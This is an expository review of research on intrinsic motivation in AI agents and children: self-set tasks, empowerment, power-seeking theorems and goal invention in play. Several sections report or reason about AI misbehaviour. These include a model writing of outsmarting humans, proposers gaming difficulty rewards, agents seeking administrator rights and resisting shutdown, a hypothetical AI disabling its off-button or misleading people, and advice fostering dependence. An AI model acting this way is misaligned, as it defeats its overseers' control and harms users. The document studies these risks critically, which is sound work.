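While training the Llama model, Zhao and colleagues noticed disturbing passages in its reasoning. In the one they quote, the model wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They call this an "uh-oh moment" and conclude that such systems still need human oversight.

The passage shows that a model trained this way can write such a sentence, but not how often it does so, whether the training caused it, or whether the model would ever act on it. The proposer's reward may also have encouraged this kind of language, because it favors puzzles that a solver usually gets wrong, and writing such a puzzle means trying to outsmart whoever attempts it. To find out whether the training was responsible, researchers would need to count similar passages from the model before and after training, and from a model trained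 on human-written problems.

Safety tests give better evidence of a problem. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gave Absolute Zero models standard tests of how they respond to harmful requests. All the models did worse after training on tasks they had set themselves. When the researchers reran the training on two 7-billion-parameter models and tested them every ten steps, safety fell gradually over 200 steps. The results show that the models became less cautious, but not that they were trying to outwit anyone. Comparing the models before and after training also can't separate the effect of choosing their own tasks from the effect of 200 more steps of training on code.

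### Hard but pointless

By 2026, researchers had extended the method well beyond short programs. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) traces the method from Absolute Zero to R-Zero, which also starts with no human-written tasks, and to Agent0, which adds tasks that require tools. Longer runs showed that difficulty has a serious weakness as a standard, because a proposer can make a problem hard without making it useful.

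Bailey and colleagues saw this happen in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. Their solver had 3,323 target theorems to prove, and for each one it had not yet proved, the proposer wrote a related practice problem. When the researchers rewarded the proposer only for difficulty, it eventually wrote long, convoluted statements. More than 80% of them had conclusions that joined several claims with "or", compared with under 10% of the targets, and the average conclusion was nearly ten times as long as a target's. The solver had more practice problems than under the researchers' full method but proved fewer targets.

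The full method adds a judge, a copy of the same model that scores each practice problem for its relevance to the target and the clarity of its wording. The researchers multiply this score by the difficulty reward. They estimate that with enough training the solver would prove 67.1% of the targets with the judge and 65.5% without it, a small difference because the estimates can vary by about 1.1 points. Connecting the practice to the targets mattered more. When the proposer had no judge and couldn't see the unsolved theorems, its problems were difficult, but the solver did no better than when it practised only on the targets.

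The judge also depended on human taste. Bailey and colleagues read the problems from a long trial run and changed the judge's instructions to penalise the faults they found. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) addresses the same tendency towards needlessly complex theorems with a mathematical measure of diversity, which rewards a proposer for covering more of the space of theorems.

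CompassPlay replaces the difficulty reward with an estimate of how much a task would help. Training on a task moves the model's parameters in some direction. CompassPlay compares that direction with the one that would improve the model on a set of reference problems, and the proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the directions match and 0 if they are unrelated. The proposer still earns this reward only for tasks that the solver sometimes gets right. With 32 mathematics problems as the reference, the model scored 1.5 points higher on coding and 2.7 points higher on mathematics than with the difficulty reward, though the mathematics scores varied by about that much between runs.

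The new reward also had a loophole. In a theorem-proving experiment, the proposer could see its reference theorem, and the easiest way to match that theorem's direction was to copy it. By the 75th round, 96% of the eligible proposals were near copies, many with only the names changed. The researchers fixed this by reducing the reward for proposals that resembled the reference.

### Hard for whom?

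Difficulty also depends on who is attempting the task. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) accounts for this by updating its standard after every round, so that the proposer has to keep up with an improving solver. This is sensible for training, but a repair's value to the users of a software library doesn't depend on how hard the agent finds it. If the maintenance agent can fix a serious fault every time, Absolute Zero's formula scores that repair zero. A less able agent that succeeds a quarter of the time would score 0.75 for the same repair, even though the operator would prefer the more reliable agent's repair.

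The score can change even when the solver's ability doesn't. Bailey and colleagues found that one training method made the solver give nearly the same answer on every attempt. Its success rate on most problems was then either 0 or 1, which left the proposer with almost nothing to learn from.

An agent can also create difficult problems. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) trains a model to write software-engineering exercises by planting bugs in working code. A good bug makes a previously passing test fail, and the solver can fix it on some attempts but not others. This is useful practice in a disposable copy of the code, but a maintenance agent that chose its goals by difficulty alone would also have reason to plant bugs in the live library whenever it ran out of suitably difficult bugs to fix.

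### What a checker leaves out

All these methods need a way to tell whether the solver has succeeded. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) found that how tasks are filtered before training can matter more than the reward. Its solver predicted the output of Python programs, at first with about 14% accuracy. When the system admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice, accuracy rose to 67–71%. When it admitted everything, accuracy fell below 1%, whichever reward was used.

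One of the rewards was based on how often the solver gave the same answer, whether or not that answer was correct. If 12 of its 16 answers to a question matched, each of those 12 received a reward of 0.75. The solver still learned to predict outputs correctly when the check was in place, but without it, the solver learned to give the same wrong answer every time. Rewarding correct answers didn't prevent the collapse either, because training filled up with programs whose output could vary from run to run.

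Small leaks were hard to spot. When the system let in 5% of the programs that failed the check, the gap in training between how much the solver agreed with itself and how accurate it really was rose from 0.16 to 0.44. But scores on separate test problems held up until the system let in a much larger share of them.

A strict check keeps training stable by ruling out many possible goals. Absolute Zero accepts only programs that give the same output every time. A maintenance agent with this rule would reject unstable tests, which are what its operator most wants fixed. The operator could write a better check, such as requiring two hundred runs without a failure. It is much harder to write one for clearer documentation or for a design that other programmers will find easy to change.

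*Explorer-Zero* (2026) applies self-proposed tasks to longer jobs with several steps and applications. Its filter requires a task description, a list of subtasks without repetition, and evidence that the proposer encountered the applications and objects the proposal mentions. The share of proposals that pass rises from about 45% to about 80% during training. The filter catches badly formed tasks, but it can still pass tasks that are not worth doing.

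Difficulty is hard to define in subjects where answers can't be reliably checked. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) explains that a proposer without a clear measure of success can't reliably match tasks to the solver's ability, and may swing between trivial tasks and ones that are far too hard. Such a proposer also tends to produce tidy, familiar tasks and neglect rarer kinds, such as those that depend on a subtle metaphor.

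## Empowerment: acting to keep more outcomes within reach

Competence depends on a goal, but an agent can also value having many options before it has chosen among them. Empowerment measures how much an agent is able to do, whatever it later chooses. A driver with a full tank has more empowerment than one who has run out of petrol, wherever they want to go. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed the measure in 2005. According to *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014), its creators hoped to find what is common to drives as different as saving money, leading a gang and staying healthy, all of which give someone more control over what happens next.

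### Counting outcomes in bits

An agent's empowerment in a given situation is

E = max I(A; S), where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S|A)

A is the agent's action and S is what the agent observes afterwards. H(S), the entropy of S, is the uncertainty about the observation when the action is unknown. H(S|A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. The difference between them is the mutual information, which is how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the observation.

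Suppose a panel has four buttons, and each lights a different lamp. If the agent presses all four equally often, H(S) is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The button determines the lamp, so H(S|A) is zero and the agent has 2 bits of empowerment. If it can press three times and the panel displays the order in which the lamps came on, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible results, and empowerment over three steps is 6 bits, since each extra bit doubles the number of outcomes.

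Outcomes count only if the agent controls them. If every button lit one of the four lamps at random, knowing which button was pressed would not reduce uncertainty about which lamp would light, and empowerment would be 2 − 2 = 0 bits. If each button lit its own lamp half the time and one of the other three otherwise, empowerment would be only 0.21 bits. A television that changes channels at random therefore gives the agent no empowerment, while a remote control with twelve working buttons gives it 3.6 bits.

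"Max" means the formula uses the mixture of actions that would give the most mutual information, even if the agent behaves differently. An agent that always presses the first button still has 2 bits of empowerment, because it could press the others. Empowerment depends on the agent's present situation, not its history. Novelty and learning progress fade as an agent gets used to an activity, but Salge and colleagues point out that empowerment still gives it a reason to act when there is nothing new to learn.

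The table applies the measure to the agent that maintains a software library. It shows how many different results the agent could bring about after finishing each project.

| Project | Outcomes within reach afterwards | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Reading random identifiers in the logs | 4 | 2 bits |
| Repairing the unstable test | 5 | 2.3 bits |
| Learning to use the profiler | 8 | 3 bits |
| Rewriting the parser | 16 | 4 bits |
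| Acquiring administrator rights | 64 | 6 bits |

The numbers are invented, but administrator rights would rank first under most realistic assumptions, because they add options without removing any. Control over six on/off settings gives 2⁶ = 64 outcomes. The formula counts them equally, so the agent has 6 bits of empowerment even if the library works under one combination of settings and crashes under the other 63.

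### Players who make useful things

The largest study of empowerment in people, *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023), analysed 29,493 people playing the online game Little Alchemy 2. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine two elements at a time to make new ones. The game has 720 elements, but only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations make anything. Players get no money or points. On average they tried 158 combinations and ended up with 51 elements.

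Brändle and colleagues defined an element's empowerment as the number of other elements it can help to make. Combining life with clay makes a human, which leads to 83 more elements, whereas combining life with space makes an alien, which leads to one. This measure counts options instead of calculating mutual information, but it captures much the same idea.

Because players don't know in advance what a combination will produce, the researchers trained neural networks on parts of the game to estimate what someone with ordinary knowledge of the world might expect. They then compared each combination a player tried with a random one the player could have tried. Expected empowerment predicted players' choices better than a preference for seldom-used elements did, with regression coefficients of 0.38 versus 0.22. Players were also more likely to keep playing after making empowering elements.

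A simpler explanation is that people like combinations that work. This preference is hard to separate from empowerment, since a combination that makes nothing can't empower anyone. When the researchers compared successful choices only with other successful combinations, and failures only with failures, the coefficient for empowerment was 0.08. That analysis used the game's true structure instead of the networks' estimates, so its coefficient isn't strictly comparable with the original one, but the result suggests that much of the original effect came from a preference for success. Players also strongly tended to reuse elements they had just used, partly because the game leaves these on the screen. Empowerment still predicted their choices when the researchers accounted for this.

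Brändle and colleagues also tested whether people need to understand what they are making. They recruited 97 people for a smaller version of the game and 98 for one with the same structure but scrambled pictures and nonsense names. Unlike the online players, these participants earned money for new elements. Empowerment predicted choices in the meaningful version (0.30) but not in the scrambled one (−0.05). People apparently use what they know about the world to judge what an object will make possible.

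None of this shows that players wanted options for their own sake. Making elements is almost all there is to do in Little Alchemy, so someone who only wanted a large collection would also make a human before an alien. For that player, empowerment would be a subgoal. To separate the two motives, researchers would need to offer people options they know they will never use.

### People and machines in the same open world

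Alison Gopnik's group at Berkeley compared how people and artificial agents explore Crafter, a simplified relative of Minecraft in which players gather materials, make tools and try to stay alive (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025, *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*). The researchers analysed the play of 26 children, with an average age of nine, and 24 adults. They explained the controls, gave no goal or score, and let everyone play for up to 20 minutes. They also trained artificial agents for a million steps each. Some earned an intrinsic reward for reaching new or varied situations, and others earned a reward designed for the game.

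The researchers scored exploration mainly by achievements, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe. Adults outscored the agents with intrinsic rewards on every measure, and the agents needed over a hundred times as many steps as people to reach similar scores. People with higher scores also had higher empowerment and higher entropy, which here means the variety of situations they had visited. Information gain didn't reliably correlate with success, perhaps because a player can gain a lot of information by trying every action everywhere, even if most of those actions do nothing. Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that agents might do best to seek variety early and control later.

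The link between empowerment and success may be partly built into the measures. The researchers calculated each player's empowerment from the results of actions the player had tried, treated untried actions as giving no control, and added up the values across all situations. Someone who got further in the game would therefore have a higher total whatever their motive. The achievements also mark the meaningful changes a player can make in Crafter, which is close to what empowerment measures. None of the agents had empowerment as its reward, so the experiment doesn't show whether seeking it would have helped them. Many of the people, including 77% of the children, had played Minecraft before and already knew what a pickaxe was for.

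Children may also explore with particular goals in mind. Among the ten children who talked to themselves enough to analyse, those who stated goals more often ("I need to mine some stuff") unlocked more achievements per game, with a correlation of 0.8. The researchers call the result preliminary, and ten children are too few to confirm it.

### Work and play

Another experiment from the same group separated control from variety. Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, showed 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults three machines that turned one star into another. In the first machine, the slot a star went into determined whether it came out large, medium or small. The second produced the same size whichever slot people used, and the third produced a random size. If a person's choice is which slot to use, the first machine has an empowerment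 of log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, and the other two have none.

When asked which machine they would keep for work, to make new things, 49% of the children and 75% of the adults chose the empowering one. When asked which they would keep to play with, 59% of the adults still chose it, but only 31% of the children did, with their choices spread about evenly over the three machines. This is a problem for empowerment as an account of intrinsic motivation, because the children preferred the empowering machine when they had a use for it but showed no clear preference when choosing for fun.

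Much younger children do seem to enjoy control. Yiu and colleagues describe experiments from the 1970s in which Carolyn Rovee-Collier tied a ribbon from a mobile to babies' feet, so that kicking moved it. Babies as young as three months kicked to move the mobile, varying their kicks and watching the results. In similar studies, babies smiled and cooed when their own actions moved a mobile, but not when it moved regardless of what they did. These studies are good evidence that babies like having an effect, but wanting one reliable effect would explain the smiles just as well as wanting many possible effects.

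### When the agent wants more options

A baby seeking control over a mobile can't do much harm, but an AI agent that seeks control may come into conflict with the people responsible for it, because many of their safety measures limit its options. If the operator of the software library withholds administrator rights, the maintenance agent has 2 bits of empowerment instead of 6. If the operator shuts it down, only one outcome remains and it has log₂ 1 = 0 bits. An agent whose final goal is its own empowerment would therefore have a reason to resist both. It would also have a reason to acquire money, computing power and copies of itself, since each would bring more outcomes within reach.

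Many researchers think the danger extends to agents with no interest in empowerment for its own sake. They argue that an agent will usually do better at its final goal, whatever that is, if it stays switched on and has resources, so agents with very different goals will seek power as a subgoal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this instrumental convergence.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave the argument a mathematical form. Their agent moves among a finite number of states, and a reward function assigns a number to each state. Its policy is optimal, meaning that no other policy would collect more reward. They define the power of a state s as

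POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most reward the agent could collect starting from s, with later rewards discounted by γ. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent can no longer affect it. The average is over many possible reward functions.

POWER measures how well an agent could expect to do at a goal drawn at random. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been shut down is stuck in one state, so its POWER is the average reward of that state, 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers. With four such states its POWER is 4/5, and with 64 it is 64/65. Going from four states to 64 triples the agent's empowerment but raises its POWER only from 0.80 to 0.98.

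Turner and colleagues' main theorems compare actions by the options that follow them. Suppose an agent can end up shut down, switched on and repairing tests, or switched on and idle. There are six ways to assign the rewards 3, 2 and 1 to these states, and shutting down is best in two of them. If there were 64 states in which the agent stayed on, each with a different reward, shutting down would be best in one of every 65 arrangements. More generally, they prove that if the options after one action include a relabelled copy of the options after another, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the first action as favour the second. In many environments, most reward functions therefore make it optimal to avoid being shut down.

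*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the result beyond optimal policies to many other ways of making decisions, provided that changing some parameter can redirect the decision-maker towards different outcomes.

### What the theorems leave open

A theorem about most possible reward functions doesn't show which one a particular agent has. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, illustrates this with a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. Swapping the values Thorstad attaches to the two outcomes would produce a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the options would increase the share of arrangements that favour harm. Neither change makes Thorstad likely to rob anyone, because upbringing didn't assign those values at random. Training doesn't assign an AI's values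 at random either. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Turner has made the related argument that trained policies don't generally optimise the reward used to train them.

Thorstad also shows that the theorem's implications depend heavily on how the states are defined. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states (such as counting different numbers of sheep) that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Then either engineers could make agents safe by offering them Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much alike. But if the number of states in Dreamland shouldn't matter, it is hard to see why an agent should avoid shutdown because there are more states outside it.

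The theorems also concern only keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, which are far from catastrophe. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would tend to gather resources at other agents' expense. Thorstad adds that an agent can value power without being willing to do whatever it takes to get it, which is how most people value money. Thorstad also cites Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with.

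These are good reasons not to treat the theorems as a forecast of how trained systems will behave. They are much less reassuring about an agent deliberately rewarded for its own empowerment. Its designers chose a reward function that counts options instead of drawing one at random, so the reward itself would lead the agent to seek administrator rights. Dreamland would also attract such an agent, which has no reason to care that the states there are all alike. A sandbox with a million distinguishable results offers about 20 bits of empowerment, far more than control of the library. But an agent absorbed in its sandbox would repair nothing, and it would gain even more empowerment by having administrator rights as well. By contrast, an agent that wants administrator rights only for one repair has no further use for them once the repair is done.

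### Empowering people instead

Some researchers have built agents that try to increase a person's empowerment instead of their own. Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, compare such an agent to a good parent, who helps a child make choices that matter without deciding how the child's life should go. The approach also has a practical advantage, because an assistant that has to work out what someone wants can get it badly wrong, whereas this one only needs to know which actions are the person's and what follows from them.

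Their assistant maximises "effective empowerment", the mutual information between what the person does now and the states that follow, added up over time with later moments discounted. It uses the person's actual behaviour and not the best possible mixture of actions, because that is all the assistant can observe. Training works roughly as follows:

1. The system records states, the actions of both the person and the assistant, and what happened later.
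2. Neural networks learn to tell later states that really followed from a given situation and action from states taken from elsewhere in the records.
3. The system compares predictions that take the person's action into account with predictions that don't. The bigger the difference, the more the person's choice mattered.
4. The assistant receives this difference as its reward and learns to act so that the person's choices matter more, for example by moving an obstacle out of the way.

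The method did better than earlier ones at helping simulated people get past obstacles in a grid, and it also worked in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game that was too complex for those methods. Myers and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, raising effective empowerment guarantees a minimum level of success, on average, at the person's own goals. One assumption is that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states, which real goals are not. The operator of a software library wants it to work and has no use for the 63 ways to crash it, so an assistant could add many bits to the operator's empowerment without doing anything the operator cares about.

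### The other people in the room

An assistant that empowers one person can take options away from others. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the best meeting rooms for a manager, so the rest of the team can't find anywhere to meet. The assistant's objective doesn't include the team.

They measure the harm by comparing a bystander's empowerment under the trained assistant with what it would be under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. The bystander can lose empowerment when the trained assistant often chooses actions that help its user but reduce the bystander's empowerment. Suppose it makes ten more of these choices than the reference assistant would, and each lowers the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.2 bits. The bystander then loses at least 2 bits and ends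 up worse off unless the assistant's other actions make up for it. Yang and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

The researchers measured how often an assistant reduces a bystander's empowerment in small simulated grid worlds, where a user and a bystander walk towards goals while the assistant moves boxes. The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the randomly generated layouts, depending on the conditions. These percentages count any loss, however small, so they don't show how serious the losses were. Real people might also learn to work around the assistant, which the simulated bystanders couldn't do. But the frequency changed a great deal with the assistant's objective, even when the layout stayed the same, and a more capable assistant didn't always do more harm. Much of the problem therefore seems to come from the objective designers give the assistant, which they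 can change.

### A fair total

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose an objective that includes everyone. They start with C, the probability that a person would attain a particular goal if they tried, reduced for any delay. They then combine C over all the goals the person might have:

I = log₂ (sum of C² over all possible goals)

Someone who can be sure of attaining any of four goals has log₂ 4 = 2 bits, as with the four-button panel. Someone with only an even chance at each has log₂ (4 × 0.25) = 0 bits, because squaring favours options that people can rely on. The total for a group is

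P = −log₂ (sum of 2^(−ξI) over all people)

where ξ sets how strongly the formula favours equality. Take ξ = 1 and two people who use the software library. If each has 3 bits, P is 2. If the operator has 6 bits and the other user has none, P is about −0.02, although the bits add up to six in both cases. When both people start with 1 bit, no gain for one of them, however large, can make up for the other losing their last bit. An AI that followed this rule would be reluctant to reserve every meeting room for the manager. The full objective also favours power that is steady over time and doesn't depend on luck.

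Heitzig and Potham work out how an AI with this objective would behave in some simple situations. It would limit the options it offered, since people make mistakes when they have too many. An AI that maximised ordinary empowerment would instead offer as many as it could. The AI would also sometimes ask people to confirm their orders. In one example, where people give the wrong order 10% of the time, it asks once and then obeys.

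The conflict with oversight doesn't disappear. In Heitzig and Potham's model, the AI usually lets people pause it, unless they would pause it too often or lose too much while it was off. But in most versions of the model it disables the button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help. It might also gain more power than it gives, for instance by making discoveries that only it can understand, and it might mislead people about one another if false beliefs helped them cooperate. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge these possibilities and call for independent attempts to find faults in the approach. Their results are mathematical, and they have yet to test the objective on a working system. The AI would also need an accurate model of how people behave, and someone would have to choose the list of possible goals. They suggest that an AI could give more weight to the goals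 people seem to have, but it would then have to work out what people want, which the approach was meant to avoid.

People can also come to depend on the help. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an AI that can only give advice. A fraction ε of the person's behaviour follows that advice, and after each exchange it becomes

(1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

where η is how much the latest message encourages reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. With η = 0.1 and δ = 0.02, someone who follows the advice 10% of the time will follow it 19% of the time after one more exchange, and eventually about 83% of the time. As ε rises, the person can guarantee less and less by their own choices, even if their goals never change. In one of Oberman's examples, an AI rewarded for approval does best by simply answering questions if the conversation lasts fifteen rounds,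 but by building up reliance if it lasts sixteen.

Oberman's AI seeks approval rather than human empowerment, but a measure of empowerment may not reflect this loss of skill either. An operator who can get any change made by asking the maintenance agent has many outcomes within reach, and would score highly even after forgetting how to repair a test. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume a small chance that it will one day start acting at random, or even against people's interests. It would then have a reason to make sure the operator could still manage without it.

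## Goals invented in play

Children at play often make things harder for themselves without any obvious benefit. They go down a slide backwards, or try to cross the dining room without touching the floor. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science loosely defines play as willingly taking on seemingly unnecessary burdens for the player's own idiosyncratic ends. According to Smith and Pellegrini (2013), young children typically spend between 3% and 20% of their time and energy on play, and they play longer and more vigorously after being confined to a classroom for a while.

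This behaviour is hard to explain with any of the theories of intrinsic motivation covered so far. In one experiment, a child followed a spiral path on a carpet to reach a box of stickers, went round five times, and at one point put the stickers back in the box before setting off again. By the fifth lap, the novelty bonus 1/√N has fallen to 0.45. The path holds no surprises, the child could already walk, and the extra laps open up no new options. The formulas all predict that the child would take a sticker and find something else to do.

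### Taking the long way round

That experiment comes from *Not Playing by the Rules* (Chu and Schulz, 2023), which tested children at an American children's museum. The researchers first tested whether children associate play with wasted effort. Twenty-four children, mostly between three and six, watched three stories in which two characters did the same job. In one story, a character picked up sticks from the ground while another jumped for sticks in a tree. When asked who was playing, 14 children chose the inefficient character in all three stories, and nine more did so in two. However, the inefficient actions were also more eye-catching, and the experimenter knew which answer the researchers expected.

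The sticker experiment tested what children do themselves. Each of 38 four- and five-year-olds got one errand and one invitation to play, in different rooms. One room had the stickers at the centre of the spiral. The other had a cup of pencils on a low desk and more pencils stuck to the wall, some too high to reach without jumping. For the errand, the experimenter said she needed a pencil or some stickers and asked for help. For play, she suggested a game of trying to get a pencil or some stickers.

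Of the 38 children, 7 took a harder way on the errand and 25 did in play. The difference was clear for the stickers, where 12 of 19 children took a harder way in play and none did on the errand. For the pencils, 13 of 19 did in play and 7 of 19 on the errand, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

The children who chose a harder way behaved consistently. All 13 who went for a pencil on the wall reached straight up for it, and 11 of the 12 who avoided the direct route to the stickers kept to the spiral. Chu and Schulz call this "conditionally rational". In the usual model of rational action, a person picks whatever gives the largest reward minus cost. If the stickers are the only reward, the direct route is always the best choice. The children seem to have changed what counted as success, for example by requiring themselves to stay on the path, and then pursued the new goal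 efficiently.

Any behaviour is efficient for some goal, so this explanation would be empty if the children had wandered about. It has some content because they followed the path accurately. But the researchers had laid the path and stuck up the pencils, so most of the children took up a challenge that was already there. Only a few clearly added a challenge of their own, such as the child who used one pencil to swat at another and the one who walked the spiral backwards.

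Chu and Schulz then ran a search experiment twice. In one task, a ball was equally likely to be in a single drawer or somewhere among twelve others. Opening the single drawer first gives 1 bit of information, while opening one of the twelve gives about 0.25 bits. In the other task, children looked for a button that played music on a toy with two buttons or a toy with eight. Each child first did one task for a practical purpose, such as finding the ball to roll it down a ramp, and did the other as a game of hide-and-seek.

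| Children | Chose the larger set for a practical purpose | Chose the larger set in play |
|---|---|---|
| Four- and five-year-olds, first run (40) | 23% | 60% |
| Four- and five-year-olds, second run (40) | 25% | 75% |
| Three-year-olds (29) | 59% | 76% |

The older children switched towards the larger set in both runs, although 60% is not reliably above an even split (p = 0.27). Of the 54 who chose it for play, 36 correctly said that the smaller set would be easier. Only 12 of the 29 three-year-olds identified the easier search, so their choices may just reflect a preference for the bigger toy.

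The results of the search task challenge theories of learning less than the spiral results do. If a child assumed that the experimenter would hide the ball in whichever set the child picked, searching the single drawer would provide no information, while finding the ball among the twelve drawers would provide 3.6 bits. Someone who wanted information, or a moderate challenge, would therefore also choose the twelve drawers. Chu and Schulz reply that children do not enjoy extra difficulty in general, since few would walk twice as far to the school bus for fun. They suggest that part of the pleasure may come from choosing the extra effort oneself.

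All these results also depend on what children think "play" means. *Children's play differs from both exploring and exploiting* compared how children behaved when prompted to play, explore, exploit or do whatever they liked, both in a foraging task and with an ordinary playset. Their behaviour differed, and those told to play were especially likely to set themselves new goals. This is evidence that play is more than exploration, though the children were still responding to an adult's words.

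### Inventing goals on a blank grid

In *Explore, Exploit, Create*, Diggs-Galligan, Chu and colleagues (2021) gave people more room to invent. Participants had about five minutes to play with a grid of 64 buttons that turned blue and made sounds, with no instructions about what to do. The researchers expected them to try the buttons, repeat the sounds they liked, and then start making things such as symmetrical patterns and recognisable pictures.

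In the study, 140 adults and 19 children aged three to eight invented a wide variety of goals. They planned and took effortful actions to achieve them, although nobody rewarded them. The group published only an abstract, without counts of the goals or the people who invented them, and 19 children are too few to show how invention changes with age. But the result is better evidence of invention than the spiral, because the grid didn't suggest any particular picture.

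### What a foolish goal is good for

Chu, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2024), in *In praise of folly*, argue that a goal can help people think even if achieving it is useless or impossible. A goal contains information about what would count as a solution, so a person can use it to generate plans and reject bad ones without waiting for evidence from the world. One of their examples is Gareth Wild, who set out to park in every space in a supermarket car park.

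This goal gives people a reason to plan, because planning can save many visits. If there are 200 spaces, someone who took a space at random on each visit would need nearly 1,200 visits on average to use them all, because towards the end most visits would repeat an old space. With a map and a record of the spaces already used, 200 visits could be enough. A warehouse inspector with no interest in car parks could use the same method. Chu and colleagues make this point about culture in general. People can pass on a plan without the motive that produced it, and later generations can adapt it to their own purposes.

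A goal that a programmer invents for fun could also turn out to be useful. Someone maintaining a software library might try to make every test pass on a computer whose clock is set to 1970, even though nobody needs this. The attempt might reveal that an unstable test fails whenever it starts before midnight and ends after it, and the fix would still be useful long after the programmer lost interest in the original goal.

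Other research fits parts of the account. *A goal-centric outlook on learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) reviews evidence that a person's goal shapes how they represent a situation, their possible responses and the outcomes. For example, clocks matter to the programmer only because of the whim. In *Goals, Play, and Cognitive Pragmatism* (Chu, 2023), adults and children endorsed speculative ideas that lacked evidence, mainly because the ideas would answer the question they had been asked. This helps people think beyond what they know, but it can also lead them to accept false ideas.

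None of this shows that inventing goals improves anyone's thinking. Chu and Schulz call their ideas about the larger role of play speculative, and their experiments didn't test whether children who took the spiral had better ideas afterwards.

### Does play pay off later?

A defender of the learning theories can reply that play teaches things over years that an experiment lasting minutes would miss. A child who walks backwards may be improving their balance, and one who invents rules may be learning how rules work. One possible mechanism is multitask preplay, a theory described in the Kempner Institute's *Leveraging Modern AI to Catalyze a New Era*. In this theory, people pursuing one goal also work out how they would achieve another, so they already know what to do if the second goal later becomes their task.

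There is little direct evidence that play has long-term benefits. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites a study in which kittens raised with and without toys became equally successful hunters, and another in which how much young meerkats played did not predict how well they later hunted or defended territory. The encyclopedia also reports little evidence that pretend play improves children's language, social skills or executive function (the ability to plan and control one's behaviour). Smith and Pellegrini still think that play has developmental benefits, but warn that enthusiasm for play has led people to exaggerate the evidence.

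These findings concern particular kinds of play and particular skills, so a broader benefit remains possible. Chu and Schulz themselves suggest that arbitrary goals may help children discover new ways of exploring, which they would miss if they only did what looked informative at the time. The two accounts therefore overlap, and the learning account can't be refuted if any later benefit counts as learning.

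A test would need to separate gains in knowledge or skill from gains in ideas. Researchers could randomly assign children to spend the same amount of time either inventing goals with a set of materials or practising goals chosen by an adult. Later they would test each child's knowledge of the materials and skill in handling them, and ask for solutions to an unfamiliar problem that required neither. If inventing goals is mainly a way of learning, the inventors should gain more knowledge and skill, and any better solutions should come from children who gained more of these. If it helps people think, the inventors should produce more good solutions even when they know no more than the others. If they do no better on either test, play might be a by-product of other useful behaviour, as some biologists suspect of dolphins that blow bubbles when there are no fish to trap.

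### Writing goals as programs

To build a machine that invents goals as people do, engineers need a way to write such goals down. In *Goals as reward-producing programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) asked people online to explore a simulated child's bedroom and make up a single-player game with a scoring system. The researchers paid participants $10, plus $2 if the game met the rules, so people invented these goals on request. The researchers then translated 98 of the games by hand into short programs, each of which reads a record of what a player did and returns a score.

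One participant's game, in words, has four parts:

- **Setup:** Put a green golf ball near the door and leave it there. Have at least one dodgeball near it.
- **Play:** Stand beside the golf ball and the door, and throw dodgeballs so that they come to rest in a six-sided bin.
- **End:** Stop after throwing the same dodgeball more than once, or after throwing three different objects.
- **Score:** Get 10 points for each different object that lands in the bin.

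A program of this kind recognises a throw by checking for three events in order: the player holds the ball, the ball moves while nobody is holding it, and the ball comes to rest in the bin. A ball that starts in the bin therefore scores nothing.

The games shared many components. Of the 126 kinds in the programs, the five most common made up nearly half of all uses, while 63 appeared only once. People also relied on common sense about objects. They threw balls and stacked blocks, and a few threw blocks, but nobody proposed stacking balls.

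Davidson and colleagues then built a system to generate new games:

1. It makes 1,024 damaged copies of each human game by replacing a random part, which gives 100,352 bad examples.
2. It learns a formula that scores the human games above the damaged ones, using 89 features such as a program's length and whether players have ever managed the actions it requires.
3. Starting from random programs, it repeatedly changes and combines them, and keeps the highest-scoring game in each of 2,000 categories. The categories depend on things such as how much throwing or stacking a game involves.

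The human games fell into only 47 of the categories. The researchers evaluated 30 human games, 30 "matched" generated games from the same categories, and 30 "unmatched" generated games from categories with no human example. A hundred new participants each rated nine games without knowing where they came from. The table shows how much higher the human games scored on the scale of the researchers' statistical model. Asterisks mark differences that are unlikely to be due to chance.

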